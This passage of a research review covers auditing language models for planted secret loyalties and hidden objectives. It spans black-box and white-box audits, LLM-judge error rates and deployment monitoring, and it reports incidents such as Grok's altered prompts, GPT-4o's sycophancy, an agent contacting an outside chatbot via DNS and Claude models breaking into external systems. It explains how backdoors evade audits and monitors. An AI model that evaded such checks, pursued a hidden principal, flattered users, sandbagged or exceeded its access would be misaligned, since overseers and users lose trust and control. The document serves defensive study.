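| 7 billion, less selective | 77.0% | 22.0% | 19% |

Model size made almost no difference. The less selective version also tended to favour politicians who resembled the principal. It encouraged extreme action in 9 of 17 conversations about one such politician, but in none of 11 about one who resembled the principal less.

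In ordinary conversations the loyal models behaved almost exactly like the originals. Lamerton and Roger measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence each token gives about which of two models wrote it. For the main 7-billion-parameter model, the divergence was 0.0043. At that rate, someone who could see both models' probabilities would need about 700 tokens, or roughly a page of text, to be 20 to 1 confident which model had written it. A test for any change could therefore detect the extra training quite easily.

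### What the auditors had to know

Lamerton and Roger audited the models in two ways, at five levels of knowledge. For the static audits, they wrote 10 prompts for each of five methods and collected three answers to each prompt. The methods included asking the model outright whom it served, writing the beginning of its answer, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. For the other audits, they used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic in which an AI agent plays a user over many turns. The counts below combine the three main models.

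| What the auditor knows | Detections in 450 static answers | Petri's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | Close to those of untouched models |
| 2. Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 | Close to those of untouched models |
| 3. Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0 | Close to those of untouched models |
| 4. Level 2, plus the principal | 21 | Close to those of untouched models |
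| 5. All of the above | 52 | Higher, but not consistently for the 7-billion model |

At level 4, detection rates for individual methods and models ranged from 0% to 17%. The highest rate (5 of 30) came from questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly. In Lamerton and Roger's earlier version of the experiment, with a third as many answers, direct questioning never worked at this level. The ranking of the methods is therefore unreliable, but the auditors found nothing at levels 1 to 3 in either version.

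Knowing the activation condition did not help, probably because most of the static prompts ask about a loyalty without recreating the situation that activates it. An auditor who tries to recreate that situation knows to pose as an extremist but still has to guess whom the extremist supports.

At a detection rate of about 5% at level 4, a hundred prompts have a 99% chance of producing at least one true confession, which would be enough if the auditor could recognise it. However, models often invent hidden objectives when asked leading questions. Lamerton and Roger removed these false confessions by comparing them with the loyalty they had planted, which a real auditor could not do. On the other hand, they counted a confession only if it included the politician, the condition and the behaviour, although the politician's name alone would have helped a real auditor.

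At level 5, people who read Petri's conversations found loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of those with the three main models. But the untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, more than the version with the planted loyalty, because it was willing to help extremists. An auditor without a clean copy for comparison could have wrongly concluded that it was loyal.

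Some of the failures may be due to a fragile loyalty rather than a weak audit. Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7-billion-parameter models on data that contained far more ordinary conversation. These models showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the test conversations, but in only 3 of 60 conversations with Petri at level 5. A preference that rarely appears when an agent plays the right kind of user might rarely appear with real users either. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable.

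### Swapping in other politicians

An auditor who suspects a particular principal can repeat the audit with other names. Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-parameter model. They gave the auditor the activation condition and replaced the principal with each of four other politicians. The true principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. In a static version of the test, the detection rate was 18% for the true principal (9 of 50 answers) and 4% to 8% for the others. When the auditor did not know the condition, Petri's scores did not differ meaningfully.

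This test works well for confirming a suspicion but less well for finding a principal on a long list. Suppose innocent candidates usually produce 3 false detections in 50 answers. About one in 400 would reach 9 detections by chance, so a search through 1,000 names would produce two or three false matches as well as the true one. The auditor could repeat the test on those few names with more prompts.

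The activation condition makes the search much larger. With 200 possible principals, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 400,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search too expensive, even for a moderately broad set of possibilities. A developer whose model handles millions of conversations a day could probably run this search, but it would find nothing if the right condition was not among the 100 tested.

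### Reading the training data

The planted loyalty was easier to find in the training data. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of three training datasets and asked another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

| Share of the training data that taught the loyalty | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, taught the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
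| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These samples are so small that the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 92% for 5 of 7, and from 6% to 79% for 1 of 3. The three samples together should have contained about 22 planted conversations, so the reviewing model gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. But one such rating was enough in each case, because there is no innocent reason for this kind of training data to include an assistant giving advice on political violence.

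The method would have more trouble with a rarer preference. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If those documents were mixed with a million others, a random sample of 100 would have only a 2.5% chance of including one. The reviewing model could instead read every document. In the experiment it gave its top rating to about 2% of innocent conversations, so at the same error rates it would flag about 100 of the malicious documents and more than 20,000 innocent ones.

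A more complex preference may require more training data, which would give reviewers more to find. In the same 7-billion-parameter model, a simple backdoor triggered by a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took tens of thousands.

Whether a reviewer would notice a planted preference also depends on the content of the training examples. If somebody trained the hypothetical shopping assistant to favour one brand of gloves for hospitals, each example would look like an ordinary recommendation, so a reviewer would again have to count brands by type of buyer. Lamerton and Roger also point to research suggesting that an attacker could design data to escape this kind of review altogether.

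### Blind games and benchmarks

Lamerton and Roger knew what they had planted when they wrote their prompts. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game, in which four teams examined a model without knowing what they were looking for. Marks and colleagues had trained the model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective.

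The auditors in this game had different kinds of access to the model. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questions never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label, could recover it. The result is encouraging, but the objective served no particular person or group, so the teams did not have to find a principal. Sheshadri and colleagues describe another blind game, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

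People cannot replay a blind game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark in which an AI agent is the auditor. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and another was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. They made four versions of each, for 56 models in all, varying how the model learned the behaviour and how firmly it resisted confessing.

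The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could always chat with the model, and most sets added one more tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many text fragments for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
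| Many answers with the opening already written | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same methods, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the tool for continuing text, the agent never used it.

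Having the model write the user's message worked particularly well for finding the preference that favoured Anthropic researchers. The model generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training. These messages revealed the activation condition, which an auditor would otherwise have had to guess, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, the agent found the preference in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely found the preference with chat alone. Lamerton and Roger's similar method found nothing at the first three levels, perhaps because they tried far fewer prompts.

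Other tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One hidden behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder pointed to features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding.

Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which group is most like the models that auditors will face in future.

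The benchmark measures recall but not false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The agent would presumably have made ten guesses about a clean model too, and in a real audit somebody would have to investigate all of them.

### Monitoring a model's activations

White-box monitoring examines a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The simplest tool is a probe, which turns these numbers into a single score:

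score = d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations and d₁ to dₙ are fixed weights, together called a direction. One way to choose the direction is to average the activations over two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) on prompts where it misbehaves and (1, 1) on prompts where it behaves. The direction is then (2, 0), and the two averages score 6 and 2. A new prompt with activations (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, which suggests misbehaviour.

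In 2024 researchers at Anthropic showed that probes could detect sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger appears. This suits continuous surveillance because the monitor can score every conversation without anyone having to guess the trigger. But Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* suggests that the probes may work so well partly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors, and leaves open whether they would work on a model that became deceptive in some other way. A probe for misbehaviour might also miss the shopping assistant's favouritism, since recommending a decent brand of gloves may not resemble misbehaviour inside the model.

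Anomaly detection does not require examples of misbehaviour. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes training a reference model to imitate the suspect model, then comparing their activations on each prompt. The difference stays near zero on harmless prompts and jumps on prompts that trigger the backdoor. It also starts to rise on prompts close in meaning to the trigger, because the suspect model does extra processing to distinguish them from it. An auditor could follow these smaller rises towards the trigger. With the shopping assistant, a small rise on a question from a dental clinic might lead the auditor to try hospitals. If the reference model had learned the same preference, the comparison would miss it, as with any contaminated baseline.

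Auditors can also compare a model with the earlier version it was trained from. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, before and after further training. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons usually did worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

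Several teams have tried to recover the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that sleeper agents tend to memorise the data used to plant the backdoor. Their scanner can make a model leak examples of this data, and then looks for distinctive patterns in the model's outputs and internal attention when a possible trigger is present.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered them in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports difficulty even with simple planted models, including when the researchers knew the direction associated with the attacker's goal. It also reports that crude backdoors often damage a model in other ways, such as making it easier to talk out of its safety rules. That damage could give an auditor a reason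 to look more closely.

In *AuditBench*, white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points for models that resisted confessing more firmly.

### Detecting a preference and switching it off

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations to change what the model does, whereas a probe only uses the direction to compute a score from the activations.

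In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Steering the models along a probe direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than steering them in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but somebody who downloads a suspect model does not know the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model.

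These results do not show that probes fail as detectors, because a probe can detect a preference even if changing the activations it reads does not change the preference. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives further reason to separate detection from steering. Hewitt found a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. He accepts that some concepts are easy to read from a model's activations, but warns that the model may respond in complicated ways when those activations are changed.

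Auditors can also steer a model to try to make it confess its faults. The honesty tool in *AuditBench* was built for this, but it often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

### From small planted models to frontier models

An audit that fails to find a loyalty planted in a small model is more informative than one that succeeds. If a method cannot find a fairly simple loyalty in a 7-billion-parameter model, an auditor has little reason to trust it with a subtler one. Success, however, may only reflect how the researchers planted the loyalty. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

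Models with planted preferences can also have accidental faults. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models continued past the end of their answers and invented the user's reply, because of an error in the training data. In the worst affected model, 66.3% of answers to a set of test prompts appeared to do this. A detector could have seemed good at finding hidden preferences by learning to recognise this fault instead. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

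Larger models may be harder or easier to audit. At level 5, Lamerton and Roger's static methods detected the loyalty in 5% of answers from the smallest model and 17% from the largest. In the earlier version, they also found it easier to tie the largest model's harmful answers to the principal, because the smaller models were more willing to encourage extremism in general. But results from three sizes of one model, all with the same loyalty, cannot establish a trend that extends to frontier models.

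The biggest difference is how capably a model can act on its loyalty. The Qwen models only encouraged certain users to do what those users already wanted. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* highlights the risk of a model that pursues its principal's interests all the time, without a trigger, using everything it understands about its situation. Such a model might recognise an audit and behave well until it was over.

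*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* gives three conditions that must all hold before a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe. One is that the principal can train the AI to be loyal. The experiments show that a modest research project can train a narrow loyalty into a small model, but nobody has published a test of the broad loyalty that worries Forethought.

### Whether secret loyalties can be addressed

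*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* accepts that researchers can already plant loyalties that evade black-box audits. It still argues for optimism, because a secret loyalty has to serve somebody and defenders can look specifically for that principal. A model that becomes misaligned by accident may have no beneficiary to look for.

Lamerton and Roger's results give a rough estimate of how much this helps. Knowing the principal raised static detection from 0% to about 5%, and knowing the activation condition as well raised it to about 12%. These gains support the argument, but they show that a list of suspects is not enough for an outsider who can only talk to the model. The evidence is more favourable for a developer, who can review the training data and compare the model's activations with those of an earlier version.

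Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining four defences: securing training systems, checking the data, auditing the model, and monitoring it in use to block harmful actions. They consider all four underdeveloped. They also judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for a principal, but might acquire them soon.

Several imperfect defences can work well in combination. If three checks each caught 40% of planted preferences and failed independently, together they would catch 78%. But an insider who could defeat all three at once would reduce that to nearly zero.

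A loyal model could also undermine later checks. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario in which secretly loyal AI systems do AI research and tamper with training so that their successors share the loyalty. The developer might then have no earlier version without the loyalty to compare with the new one, unless someone outside the affected team had kept a copy.

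## Experiments with automated judges of model output

An auditor can hold only a limited number of conversations with a model, but a second model, acting as a judge, can read every answer the first one gives. The hypothetical shopping assistant had such a judge, but its error rates were invented. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) measured the error rates of real judges, so it is the closest direct test of whether alerts about a model's answers are worth reviewing.

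### Ten kinds of hidden intention

Srivastav and colleagues use the term "hidden intention" for a covert agenda in a model's answers. The term is broader than a covertly inserted preference because it includes habits that nobody planned, such as flattering users. They defined ten categories and simulated each one by instructing two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3.2-3B, without changing their weights. The instructions took effect only on a chosen topic.

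| Category | What the test model did |
|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Gave evasive answers about AI |
| Authority bias | Claimed legal credentials it did not have |
| Safetyism (excessive caution) | Refused harmless questions about pizza |
| Simulated consensus | Invented general agreement about intermittent fasting |
| Unsafe coding | Wrote insecure Python code |
| Commercial manipulation | Promoted Mercedes to people asking about cars |
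| Political manipulation | Promoted far-right views on immigration |
| Selective personalisation | Echoed users' opinions about electric cars |
| Emotional manipulation | Made vulnerable users feel guilty about food |
| Disinformation | Spread falsehoods about China |

Commercial and political manipulation are the closest to a covertly inserted preference. Each category also had a second version on another topic, such as Lenovo laptops instead of Mercedes cars. The test set contained 4,000 prompts, 200 per version, and about half triggered the behaviour. Three people checked a tenth of the answers. Their majority verdict matched the intended label in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the category.

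Srivastav and colleagues also tested three public models for the ten categories. For each category, they wrote five prompts that were likely to bring out the behaviour. Each model gave at least one fitting answer in every category. The test did not measure how often such answers occur in ordinary use.

It also doesn't show that anybody intended them. One model's reply claimed to come from a licensed pharmacist, but the prompt had addressed the model as one. Another model wrote "Cheapskate Chevrolet" when a user asked about cheap cars, which looks more like a garbled sentence from a small model than covert advertising.

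### Telling the judge what to look for

Simple classifiers did badly on the test set. Srivastav and colleagues trained one for each category on a single topic, then tested it on the same behaviour with a different topic, for example refusing plant questions instead of pizza questions. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.15 for several categories.

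They then tried language models as judges. The judge received a description of the category it was looking for in one setting, descriptions of all ten categories in another, and only a general instruction to look for manipulation in the hardest. The table gives error rates averaged over the ten categories, and the precision that follows from Bayes' rule if manipulation is rare.

| Judge | What it was told | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
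|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The category | 88% | 10% | 8% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten | 91% | 29% | 3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | No category | 80% | 19% | 4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | The category | 82% | 11% | 7% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten | 82% | 21% | 4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | No category | 73% | 10% | 7% | 0.7% |
| o3 | The category | 78% | 10% | 7% | 0.8% |
| o3 | All ten | 67% | 13% | 5% | 0.5% |
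| o3 | No category | 48% | 3.5% | 12% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | The category | 93% | 15% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No category | 98% | 66% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

If 100 of 10,000 answers were manipulated, GPT-4.1, when told the category, would flag 88 of them along with 990 answers that were not manipulated, so about 8% of its alerts would be correct. On the balanced test set, the same error rates give a precision of 90%. If only 0.1% of answers were manipulated, there would be about 114 false alarms for each correct alert, a ratio similar to that of the best accounting fraud models.

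Telling the judge which category of manipulation to look for roughly halved GPT-4.1's false positive rate and cut Claude Opus 4's from 66% to 15%. The benefit varied widely between categories. When told to look for political manipulation, GPT-4.1 caught 98% of cases and flagged only 2 of 195 innocent answers. If 1% of answers contained political manipulation, about half of its alerts would be correct.

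It did much worse on commercial manipulation, where it caught 68% of cases and flagged 13% of innocent answers. GPT-5.4 caught only 49%. Oddly, GPT-4.1 caught more (96.5%) when the category wasn't named, though it then also flagged 32% of innocent answers. A recommendation for a Mercedes can be good advice, so a judge that reads only one answer has little evidence of whether it is manipulative.

Giving the judge all ten descriptions worked poorly compared with giving it only the right one. The full list raised GPT-4.1's recall but also gave it more grounds for flagging innocent answers. GPT-4.1 flagged 88% of the innocent answers in the political test.

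### Whether better models make better judges

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that neither reasoning nor greater general capability closes the gap in detection between named and unnamed manipulation. When no category was named, GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.77, the newer GPT-5.4 had 0.75, and o3, a reasoning model, had 0.57. The researchers read the reasoning that another judge, QwQ-32B, wrote out and found that it often explained away manipulative answers.

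These F1 scores come from a test set in which half the answers are manipulated, and the ranking changes when manipulation is rare. At 1% prevalence, o3's alerts would be right about three times as often as GPT-4.1's, despite its lower F1. GPT-5.4 missed more cases than GPT-4.1 but had about half the false positive rate, which would raise precision, the most important measure for rare events, from 4% to 7%.

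Some of the differences between judges may also come from different thresholds for flagging output. Claude Opus 4 flagged almost everything and o3 flagged little, but both had to answer yes or no. If a judge gives a score instead, the developer can choose the threshold.

The study provides only weak evidence for its suggestion that the problem is fundamental, because it compares just one newer model with one older one, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Some of the alarms that were labeled false were in fact correct. Each answer had a label for only one category, so a judge that noticed a different, real manipulation was marked wrong. But even if half of the false alarms GPT-4.1 raised when no category was named were correct for this reason, its precision at 1% prevalence would rise only from 4% to about 8%.

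The test set is also too small to show that a judge is accurate enough to detect rare manipulation. When GPT-4.1 was given the category, it flagged none of the 200 innocent answers in the simulated consensus test. That result is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. Showing that a judge's false positive rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 innocent answers with no false alarms.

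### Judging many answers together

Srivastav and colleagues describe their test as a best case, because the manipulation was obvious and each judge knew or could guess what counted as manipulation. But judging one answer at a time is far from the best case for a developer who has access to all of a model's traffic and could measure rates across many answers. The researchers left such rates for later work.

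A judge that is unreliable on single answers can be reliable on a group of them. For example, suppose a judge with 88% recall and a 10% false positive rate checks ten answers about cars. If the model promotes Mercedes in all ten, the judge has a 98% chance of flagging at least seven. If the model promotes Mercedes in none of them and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least seven flags is about 9 in a million.

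The judge's errors may not be independent, because it could dislike the way most models talk about cars. The developer can allow for this by giving the same judge an unrelated model's answers to the same questions. Counting brands, as with the hospital buyers, would work better for this example. Either method requires somebody to group the answers by the right topic, and detecting a preference that showed in only one answer in ten would require a much larger group.

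### Staged review

A developer can reduce false alarms through staged review, in which a screen that takes little compute reads everything and a judge that takes more compute reads only what the screen flags. If both stages have GPT-4.1's error rates with the category named, and their errors are independent, the false positive rate falls from 10% to 1%. Recall falls from 88% to 77%, but precision at 1% prevalence rises from 8% to 44%. If the judge instead repeats half of the screen's false alarms, the combined false positive rate is 5% and precision is about 14%.

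Research on other tasks suggests that language models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to only two or three independent ones and did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

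Using a judge from another company may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. The two results may differ because companies' models have become more alike as they have improved, or because the studies used different tests.

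A second stage may help more if it uses a different kind of evidence from the first. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a probe that reads the answering model's activations with classifiers that read the conversation. The probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and used less compute.

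For the shopping assistant, the second stage could rerun each flagged conversation with the brand names swapped. The result would not depend on how suspicious the original answer sounded. Rerunning 100,000 flagged conversations a day ten times each would add a million answers, about a tenth of normal traffic. Ten answers are too few to distinguish a 10% rate from a 2% rate in one conversation, so the developer would have to pool the results by type of buyer.

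The second stage cannot recover a case that the screen has dismissed. *WebOverlay* (2026) measured this loss in a system that detects pop-ups covering web pages. When the screen sent 36% of pages to the second stage, it missed 40% of the pop-ups. To catch 95% of them, it had to send 89% of pages, so it saved very little work.

A screen may also miss some kinds of cases more often than others. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested staged review on attacks against websites, using simple rules as the screen. When the rules forwarded a fifth of the traffic for further review, the system caught 97% of attacks that try to reach files outside a permitted folder. It caught only 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the rules could not distinguish most of these from ordinary requests. A simple screen could miss a planted preference for a decent brand of gloves for the same reason.

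Computing costs alone may not justify this risk. According to *Escalate or Close*, screening ten million short requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year with one small model and $614,000 with another. The shopping assistant also handles ten million conversations a day, though longer ones would cost proportionately more to screen. At $5 each, human reviews of the 100,000 daily false alerts from its hypothetical judge would cost $500,000 a day.

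### Classifiers that run in production

AI companies already use staged review on live traffic, and it raises far fewer false alarms than the judges in the experiment did. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation refused 0.38% of traffic and added 23% to computing costs.

The cost of compute determined much of the later design. Cunningham and colleagues first screened conversations with a small model that used about a third as much compute per conversation as the second stage. It passed on about 10% of traffic. For every 100 conversations, the screen therefore used as much compute as about 33 second-stage reviews, while the second stage reviewed only about 10, so the screen accounted for 77% of the total. They replaced it with a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it uses activations that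 the model has already computed.

They tested the new system on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic ending on 1 January 2026, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. It cost about a fortieth as much as running a single large classifier on everything. *Exstill* (2026), a chip company's technical report, cites Anthropic's estimate that the system adds roughly 1% to computing costs.

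The redesign accounts for only part of the drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, a version of the earlier design refused just 0.073%. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the new system over about 1,700 hours and found one serious weakness.

If almost all the traffic was innocent, the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%, or 1/200 of GPT-4.1's rate when the category was named. Combined with GPT-4.1's recall of 88%, that rate would give a precision of 95% at 1% prevalence and 64% at 0.1%. Low precision is therefore not inevitable when developers know exactly which harm they are looking for. Even at this rate, monitoring the shopping assistant would produce 5,000 false alerts a day and only 64 true ones, because the assistant's planted preference is so rare.

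Anthropic trains the classifiers on artificial conversations generated from written lists of harmful and harmless topics. In early tests described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers reduced false positives by adding wrongly blocked topics to the harmless list and retraining the classifier. This method would not help the shopping assistant's developer, because a planted recommendation can read exactly like an honest one.

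Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested a staged version in which the probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one and sends the rest to a language model. Consulting the language model on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either method alone, though the margins of error were wide. One version outperformed the language model at about a fiftieth of the cost.

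The probes performed worse on inputs unlike their training data, especially long ones. Kramár and colleagues improved performance on long inputs by redesigning the probes, but their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's own behaviour in all external use where the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost". To estimate how often the model misbehaves, the company took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. The monitor graded any misbehaviour from 1 to 4.

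OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor flagged 34 of the tasks (0.063%) at level 3, for actions such as deleting data without asking. It flagged another 13.62%, or about 7,400 tasks, at level 1 or 2. At five minutes each, a person could review the level 3 flags in under three hours, but the others would take about 600 hours. These figures count flags rather than confirmed misbehaviour. Level 4 is for actions that form part of a broader plan, and the monitor has assigned it only by mistake or in artificial tests. The monitor tracks 11 named categories, including deception and copying data out of a system, so it might not flag a model that recommends one brand of gloves too often.

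## How deployed models are monitored and how known cases came to light

AI companies use automated monitors to check far more of their models' output than any person could read. But users were the first to notice most of the publicly known cases in which a deployed model favoured somebody. The best documented of these cases involve Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Three incidents with Grok

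In February 2025, some users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation. Its displayed reasoning mentioned an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction after users complained, and co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone. According to The Decoder, the company blamed a former OpenAI employee.

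If xAI's account is right, someone covertly inserted a preference that protected two people. It was easy to remove because it was only a line in a prompt.

Somebody changed Grok's prompt again early on 14 May. Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, and users noticed the same day. In a statement that The Decoder dates to 16 May, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and said it had restored the earlier prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI gave a similar explanation in February. xAI later also blamed the May change for an answer in which Grok doubted the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

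According to xAI's statement, quoted by VentureBeat, whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised extra checks to prevent this and a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can now look for suspicious instructions, but they have to trust that Grok uses the published prompts. An employee who can bypass review might also be able to change Grok's prompt without updating the public copy.

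xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Within about two days, users found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. The programmer Simon Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and watched it search for Musk's posts on the subject. He found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do so and thought the behaviour was probably unintended.

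xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. It said that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders could not check it against Grok's training data. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites what appears to be this case, without naming the model, as a reason to study secret loyalties.

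Users could spot each of these problems without statistics. They could read the February instruction in Grok's reasoning, the May answers were plainly off topic, and Grok 4 displayed its searches. They would have no such clue if a shopping assistant recommended a decent brand of gloves to hospitals slightly too often.

### An update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions.

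OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company then watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The flattery was unintended. OpenAI had made several changes to the model's training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked useful on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

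Before OpenAI launched the update, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Its other tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of these results and later said this was "the wrong call".

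Flattery tends to look like an improvement in a trial that measures whether users like a model. Testing ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The testers' unease was vague, but it did not depend on the flawed measurement. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over such concerns even when the numbers look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to announce subtle updates, which would help outside auditors work out what caused a change.

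### Cases from 2026

Many cases reported in 2026 involve agents, AI models that carry out tasks by using software. One OpenAI agent used DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's account of its response. An automated monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the agent.

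Anthropic took much longer to discover that its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company disclosed three incidents on 30 July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks.

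The first search missed that incident because it left out some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple screen for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Finding all four again is a useful check but weak evidence of high recall. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so the search might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of incident.

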